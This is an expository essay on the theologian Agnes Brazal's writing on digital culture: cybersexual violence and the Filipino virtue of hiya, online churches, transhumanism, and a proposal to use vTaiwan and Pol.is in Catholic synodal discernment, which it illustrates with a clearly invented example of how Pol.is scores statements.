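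### *Hiya* and cybersexual violence

In March 2018, Brazal gave a paper in Frankfurt on cyberviolence against women and the ethical role of the face. She develops the same theme in her 2020 article, where she also returns to a question from the fake news essay of why curses and personal attacks became normal on Facebook around the time of Duterte's election, even though Filipinos generally avoid criticising each other openly. Women who questioned Duterte's policies also faced sexual harassment.

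Brazal takes part of her explanation from the psychologist John Suler, who says people lose their inhibitions online because they are anonymous and unseen, and because they come to treat others as voices in their own heads or characters in a game. The philosopher Thomas Ploug adds that seeing someone's face is important evidence that the person is real, and it is easier to be cruel without that evidence.

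Brazal divides cybersexual violence into three levels. The first is using the internet to cause harm that involves a physical body, for example by recruiting victims for trafficking. She includes live-streamed sexual abuse of children in this level. Some parents in poor villages excuse this abuse because nobody touches the child, but children's rights groups report lasting trauma similar to that from physical abuse.

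The next level covers attacks on real people without physical contact, such as sexual threats. Brazal cites case studies from seven developing countries in which victims suffered panic attacks and suicidal thoughts or left the internet. She also cites a doctoral study that found the psychological effects of revenge porn similar to those of sexual assault. The last level is sexual violence against fictional characters in video games. Her case is weakest here, because no individual suffers the act. She argues that such games degrade women as a group, and cites research in which the games made male players, but not female players, more accepting of rape.

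*Hiya* is usually translated as "shame". In 1964 the Filipino psychologist Jaime Bulatao described it as a painful emotion that stops people from asserting themselves before authority, and for decades many scholars regarded shame as something to outgrow. Brazal counters this view with examples from everyday Filipino speech, in which people can feel *hiya* before themselves (*mahiya sa sarili*) and God (*mahiya sa Diyos*) as well as before others. "Nahihiya ako", literally "I feel shame", can mean that the speaker's conscience is troubled.

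She also relies on the philosopher Jeremiah Reyes, who distinguishes the *hiya* a person suffers, which resembles embarrassment, from the *hiya* a person exercises, which is self-control for the sake of others. Reyes compares the second kind with temperance in Thomas Aquinas, although temperance governs appetites for things like food and drink, while *hiya* governs how people treat themselves and each other. Brazal denies that this kind of *hiya* makes people submissive, and points to a revolutionary constitution of 1902, written under American rule, that treated *hiya* as necessary for mutual care.

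Embarrassment needs an audience, which anonymity removes, but shame before oneself or God does not depend on being seen. Brazal therefore wants to retrieve *hiya* as a virtue for the internet. She defines *hiya* as sensitivity to a loss of face and extends it to the face of the *kapwa*, the Filipino word for the other person. Someone with *hiya* therefore also minds when another person loses dignity.

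*Kapwa* emphasises what people share, above all an inner self. Brazal sees a danger in this, because someone who assumes that others are just like him may ignore what they want. So she turns to Emmanuel Levinas, the Jewish philosopher for whom other people are radically different and resist every attempt to absorb them. Levinas calls this resistance the "face", and its first command is "thou shalt not kill". Brazal also accepts Jacques Derrida's question to Levinas: how could anyone recognise another person with whom he had nothing in common? She therefore keeps both *kapwa* and Levinas's idea of difference, and adds from the Latin American philosopher Enrique Dussel that the face belongs first to the poor and excluded.

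Scholars disagree about whether a face in this sense can appear on a screen. Lucas Introna argues that a digitised face loses its power to challenge the viewer. Brazal sides with Richard Cohen, who replies that closeness in Levinas is moral rather than physical, and that people can ignore a face right in front of them. She does not accept Cohen's view that players may do as they like in a video game.

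Brazal's ideas can be applied to a single decision, though she does not work through one herself. Suppose a man receives an intimate picture of a former classmate in a group chat and is about to forward it. Embarrassment will not stop him, because she cannot see him and his friends are laughing. It may even push him to share the picture to avoid losing face with them. If he had *hiya* in Brazal's sense, he would be ashamed to forward it even if nobody found out. He would recognize from the idea of *kapwa* that she has an inner life like his, and from Levinas that she is more than the image and has not agreed to his use of it. He would then delete the picture, and probably also warn her or report the sender, since Brazal expects *hiya* to lead to action that restores the other person's face.

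This works only on someone who already has some *hiya*, and Brazal says that harassers have lost it, so she relies on outside pressure to deal with them. She wants communities to identify and sue perpetrators, and asks what new laws governments should pass and what responsibilities platforms have for abuse.

A more serious objection is that appeals to shame often end up shaming victims. The National University of Singapore's *When Everything Goes Online, It's Never Really Gone* describes a survey of 3,000 students in Singapore. Most recognised digital sexual abuse as sexual violence, but many also saw it as expected or inevitable, which the researchers connect with gender norms, shame and victim-blaming. A woman who fears disgrace may not report that someone shared an image of her, and the person who shared it may be counting on her silence.

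Brazal acknowledges that women in patriarchal societies usually carry the shame, but she argues that it belongs to the perpetrators. She wants the community to "enface" victims, or restore their name and dignity. She finds a model in Genesis, where God makes clothes for Adam and Eve after they hide in shame. If *hiya* means sensitivity to someone else's loss of face, a victim has done nothing to be ashamed of.

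This is a good answer about what *hiya* should mean. It is less convincing about how people will hear the word, since Brazal herself says that its social and moral senses become intertwined, and a relative who tells a girl to have some *hiya* probably means her clothes. Even Brazal slips once, when she includes people who "engage in cyber-prostitution" with trolls and harassers in a list of those who have lost their sense of shame. She presumably means clients and organisers, but the phrase also covers the performers, including children she has just described as victims.

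She also approves of exposing culprits publicly. Her example is from 2016, when Filipino internet users revealed the real identities of people who had slut-shamed women, and lawyers offered the victims free help. Brazal thinks exposure can redeem the perpetrator as well as the victim. She does not discuss the risks that it could ruin someone wrongly identified or draw more attention to the abuse. Exposure also seems to conflict with her 2017 advice to deny trolls attention. The two are compatible if people name the abuser without repeating the abuse, preferably after a lawyer has checked the name.

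### The cyberchurch

*Cyberchurch*, Brazal's latest book on digital culture, grew out of Rico Jacoba's doctoral dissertation, which she supervised. In the book, Brazal uses *kapwa* and Levinas for a more hopeful purpose. She and Jacoba propose that online Christian communities can be a "neighborhood of others", and they reread the parable of the Good Samaritan as a guide to meeting strangers online. They warn that without such a commitment, these communities can become echo chambers.

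They trace online churches to people who felt alienated from their parishes, to migrants in places such as the Middle East where public worship is restricted, and to the pandemic. One of their examples is Jacques Gaillot, a French bishop whom the Vatican moved in 1995 to Partenia, a desert diocese that had ceased to exist centuries earlier. Gaillot set up a website for Partenia and continued his ministry there.

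Jacoba and Brazal expect the future church to be hybrid, partly online and partly in person. They cite an American survey in which 32 per cent of hybrid congregations had grown by at least 5 per cent since 2019, compared with 6 per cent of those that met only in person. No online-only congregation reported growth. These figures do not prove that going hybrid causes growth, since thriving churches can more easily afford cameras and staff.

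Soto praises the book in a newspaper review, *Mediated communion*, but wants more on power and inequality in digital spaces. Jacoba and Brazal do acknowledge the digital divide. By their figures, about one in six people in the Philippines was still offline in January 2025. Many of them are probably poor, and liberation theology is supposed to start with the poor.

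## What has Brazal said about AI and related technologies?

Brazal has no known publication or lecture devoted to AI, and no known position on AI safety or regulation. She and De Guzman mention AI in passing, as one of the topics on which DaKaTeo members offered to help the Philippine bishops. *Longing for Transcendence*, her 2015 article with Andrea Vicini, is mostly about people who hope to merge with machines and mentions AI twice in its main text.

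The article opens with the 2014 film *Transcendence*, in which a dying AI researcher's wife uploads his mind to an experimental computer. He then cures the blind and the lame, but the people he heals join his network and he can override their decisions. Vicini and Brazal see in this a computer's "uncontrollable will to power". This comment on a film character is the closest they come to a warning about AI. They mention AI again when they explain the singularity, the point at which accelerating technology would produce an AI beyond human intelligence and control. They treat the singularity as a stage towards a new kind of human being and do not discuss how to control such an AI.

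They also take the film's failure at the box office as a sign that most people do not want this sort of transcendence. This is weak evidence, since films fail for many reasons, and many people who would like to live longer might not want to see a film about it.

### Cyborgs and posthumans

"Cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism", a hybrid of machine and living body. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960, when they proposed altering human bodies for space travel. Vicini and Brazal use it broadly, as Brazal does in her other work, to include anyone with a phone. They also draw on the philosopher Don Ihde's idea that people begin to experience the world through their tools. Someone who finds her way with a phone map, for instance, sees the streets from above.

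Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. They expect this process to eventually produce the posthuman. Because the transhuman is a stage on the way there, many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Vicini and Brazal put the number of transhumanists at about 5,000 worldwide, but they included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then a director of engineering at Google.

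Kurzweil based his promise of immortality on an analogy with computers. Until now, a person has died when the body, the "hardware", gave out. If a computer could store the mind as a file, the person could outlive any particular machine, and immortality would be "a matter of being sufficiently careful to make frequent backups". Kurzweil expected these software humans to live on the web and project a body whenever they wanted one.

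Vicini and Brazal accept pacemakers, cochlear implants and artificial hearts. With training and support, a patient can incorporate such a device and remain the same person. Bioethicists often separate therapy, which restores an ability, from enhancement, which adds one, but Vicini and Brazal doubt that the distinction helps much, because transhumanists support both. They object instead to the belief that technology is good in itself and that people must do whatever they can do. They also quote the bioethicist Thomas Koch, who says that food, housing and universal medical care would do more for human potential than any microchip.

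Koch is probably right, but a government can pay for clinics and research at the same time. Vicini and Brazal's worry that only some people would have access to the technology is also a reason to share it, and does not show that anything is wrong with it. They cite a better objection from Michael DeLashmutt, who says that posthumanists reduce a person's spiritual, material and social life to a pattern that any suitable machine could run. If a person is more than such a pattern, the upload would be an excellent imitation of someone who had died. This objection depends on whether the pattern is enough, but Vicini and Brazal do not really argue the point. They call the transhumanist view "grossly mechanistic and deterministic" and turn to theology.

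Vicini and Brazal are also unsure where the person ends and the tool begins. They draw on Haraway, who wrote that "the machine is us", but when they discuss implants they side with DeLashmutt, who holds that a tool extends a human being and remains distinct from one. Haraway distances herself from the transhumanists because she dislikes their wish to do away with the body and its pain. A reader can therefore accept her idea of the cyborg and still reject Kurzweil's idea of uploading the mind, and Vicini and Brazal seem to want to take this position.

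### The body of Christ

For Christians, "the body of Christ" can mean the human body of Jesus, the Eucharist, the Church, or the whole of creation as God will finally renew it. Vicini and Brazal think a phrase with this range can guide Christians when technology changes what a body is. Brazal had been working on the idea for at least a year. According to De La Salle University, she gave a paper on it to the Society of Christian Ethics on January 10, 2014, just before her West Coast lectures on the same theme. The article's last main section is titled "The (Cyber-)Body of Christ", so it probably grew out of these talks.

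Vicini and Brazal begin their answer to Kurzweil with embodiment. They contrast Jesus's bodily suffering with the wish to escape suffering by fleeing into the internet or becoming posthuman. The risen Jesus also has a body, and in John's gospel it still carries the wounds of the crucifixion, which they read as a sign of his continuing solidarity with people who suffer. Christians and transhumanists both hope to overcome death, but the risen Jesus keeps his scars, while a software human could presumably delete them.

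A transhumanist might reply that curing a disease is not the same as running away from the sick. Vicini and Brazal would have to agree, since they accept medical implants and say that suffering in itself is not God's will. They need a way to distinguish relieving suffering from abandoning those who suffer, but they do not state one. Their article suggests that the difference is whether some people escape and leave the rest behind, because they locate God in the struggles of the "nobodies" whom the digital economy overlooks.

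The next theme, sacramentality, supports a much more positive view of machines. In a sacrament, material things such as bread and wine make the sacred present. The theologian Elaine Graham argues that things people make can do this as well as things found in nature, and Vicini and Brazal conclude that Christ is present in all bodies, "even cyborgs". They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who describes communion as taking another body into one's own, much as a cyborg takes in a device.

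The comparison is ingenious, but it could justify almost any technology that joins a machine to a body, whether an insulin pump or a tracking chip. Vicini and Brazal add the condition that people must use the network to include others and keep the peace. This condition provides nearly all of the moral guidance, and it would do so without the comparison.

Vicini and Brazal treat difference and solidarity together. Paul compared the Church to a body with many different members, and he rebuked Christians in Corinth because the better-off ate and got drunk at the Lord's Supper while others went hungry. Vicini and Brazal see the same offence in the digital divide. In the figures they cite from 2013, only 39 per cent of the world's population was online, and access in North America was almost four times that in Africa. Women in developing countries were nearly 25 per cent less likely than men to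 use the internet. Vicini and Brazal want public institutions to provide free information in many languages. They also take up Pope John Paul II's call for poorer people to help produce online content and shape the policies that govern it.

This is the most persuasive part of their answer, partly because non-Christians can accept it too. It concerns who gets a say in a networked society, a question Brazal returned to eight years later with the Church in mind. It does not address whether an upload would survive as a person.

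### A Taiwanese model for the Church

Pope Francis wanted the synodal process to include people "on the periphery who are often excluded and forgotten", as its official handbook puts it, and even people who have left the Church. In *Synodality and the New Media* (2023), Brazal expects such wide participation to bring theological conflict, and asks how the Church can get past a deadlock. For example, a diocese evenly divided over whether women can be deacons could consult for years without reaching agreement. Brazal proposes that the Church follow the example of vTaiwan, an online and offline process for discussing policy that Taiwan's government and activists set up together. She hopes it can help Catholics discern the *consensus fidelium*, the agreement of the faithful on a matter of belief. She lectured on the proposal in Spokane on March 20, 2023, the day the article came out, according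 to Gonzaga University's *Flannery Lecture* (2023).

vTaiwan began in 2014, after student protesters had occupied Taiwan's parliament, and its best-known case was a 2015 consultation on how to regulate Uber. Its results never bound the government, which brought it few new cases after 2018. Volunteers kept it going, and in 2023 it joined a project, funded by OpenAI, on how the public could help set rules for AI. Brazal's model was therefore past its peak as a way of making policy when she wrote about it. The Church could easily repeat this experience, since people tire of consultations that those in charge are free to ignore.

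The idea has found some use in religious settings. A De La Salle thesis, *Interreligious Dialogue and New Media*, examines interfaith groups in Singapore and finds that they could include many more people online. It draws guidelines for them from vTaiwan, a Malaysian project and the synodal process.

### How Pol.is looks for agreement

vTaiwan has relied on Pol.is, software that collects votes on short statements. Brazal does not mention it or its algorithm in her abstract, but the IxTheo catalogue lists Pol.is among the subjects of *Synodality and the New Media*. It works roughly like this:

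1. Organisers choose a topic and post a few short statements.
2. Participants agree, disagree or pass on each one, and can add statements of their own. They cannot reply to one another, which leaves trolls with little to do.
3. The software turns each person's votes into a position on a map, so that people who voted alike sit close together, and then divides the map into groups. It does not need to know anyone's age, sex or politics.
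4. It picks out statements that have support in every group.

Suppose a diocese consults 100 Catholics about women's ministry, and the software finds a group of 60 and a group of 40. All the statements and numbers here are invented.

| Invented statement | Agree in group A (60 people) | Agree in group B (40 people) | Agree overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Church should ordain women as deacons | 54 (90%) | 4 (10%) | 58% |
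| A trained woman may lead Sunday prayers when no priest can come | 51 (85%) | 30 (75%) | 81% |
| The diocese should pay women for pastoral work | 48 (80%) | 36 (90%) | 84% |

Ordination would win a simple majority vote. But Pol.is can also score a statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it, with a small adjustment when there are few votes. Ordination scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 this way, because group B rejects it. Sunday prayers score 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64, and pay scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

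The diocese now has two things it could do next month with support from both sides, which is worth having after years of argument, but it still has no answer about ordination. The method suits a subject like taxi regulation, where people can settle parts such as insurance and licensing one by one, but doctrine is harder to divide. Somebody might write a statement about deacons that both groups could accept, but that statement might well only call for further study.

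### Votes and the sense of the faithful

Brazal's abstract does not address the main objections, though her other writing suggests replies to some of them. The most obvious objection is that people on the periphery are often offline. In Thinking Faith's *A new world and a new mission*, Cardinal Michael Czerny reports that 66 per cent of the world's population had internet access at the start of 2024, far more than in 2013, but a third of humanity still lacked it. An offline component like vTaiwan's would help, because parish volunteers could read the statements aloud and record the votes of people without a phone.

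Besides having access, people also have to want to take part. An open vote on Pol.is could attract the same unusually well-educated respondents as Brazal's survey on women deacons. It could also attract fake accounts like those in her 2017 essay for CTEWC. If a campaign created enough of them, the software might show a group of Catholics who do not exist. A diocese could prevent this by registering voters through parishes, but would then probably lose the people who have left the Church.

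Those former members also raise a theological problem. The Second Vatican Council taught that the faithful as a whole, bishops and laypeople together, cannot err in belief when they agree. Theologians connect this agreement, the *consensus fidelium*, with the *sensus fidei*, an instinct for the truth of the faith that believers are supposed to have. In *Reflections on the Emerging Theology of Synodality*, Phillips observes that the *sensus fidei* seems to imply practising the faith, and thinks theologians still need to work out how much weight consensus should carry. If Phillips is right, a vote by someone who left the Church twenty years ago cannot count towards the *consensus fidelium*, though the Church might still learn from it.

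Brazal could propose that a diocese let everyone submit statements but treat only the votes of practising Catholics as evidence of what the faithful believe. The diocese would then hear from survivors of abuse who have left the Church, who know things that regular churchgoers do not. That would be a reasonable compromise, although somebody would have to decide who counts as practising. The Pol.is score also helps her case, because support across opposing groups is closer to the Council's idea of agreement than a bare majority is.

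The same score creates a difficulty for a liberation theologian. Suppose 90 per cent of tenant farmers in a parish want the Church to back their claim to land, and 10 per cent of the landowners agree. The claim scores 0.09, the same as ordination in the invented diocese, and ranks too low to be noticed. A method that rewards common ground lets the well-off veto such claims, which is hard to reconcile with taking the side of the poor. Brazal could answer that the map at least shows where the two groups disagree, and that a church can read it without adopting the highest-scoring statements. But the Church would then need a reason other than the votes to side with the farmers.

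If bishops shared their teaching authority, as Brazal proposed in her yin-yang article, they would presumably have to take a Pol.is result seriously but could still question it, since she says the Church should "discern" it. How far laypeople's share in such decisions can grow is still disputed. Sawa (2026), in *Laypeople in Discernment and Governance of the Catholic Church*, looks for ways to extend that share and for its theological limits.

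At the Rome synod of October 2023, by contrast, laypeople voted alongside bishops, and organisers put participants into small groups by language, so nobody could choose to sit only with allies. Talking for days can change people's minds in ways that tapping "agree" or "disagree" probably does not. But a few hundred people cannot represent more than a billion Catholics, and Pol.is can handle far larger numbers. An online vote could find the statements worth discussing, and small groups could then discuss them. There is time to try this, because the process that Francis approved in March 2025 runs until an assembly in October 2028. To avoid vTaiwan's decline, a bishop could promise beforehand to respond publicly to every statement that all the groups supported.
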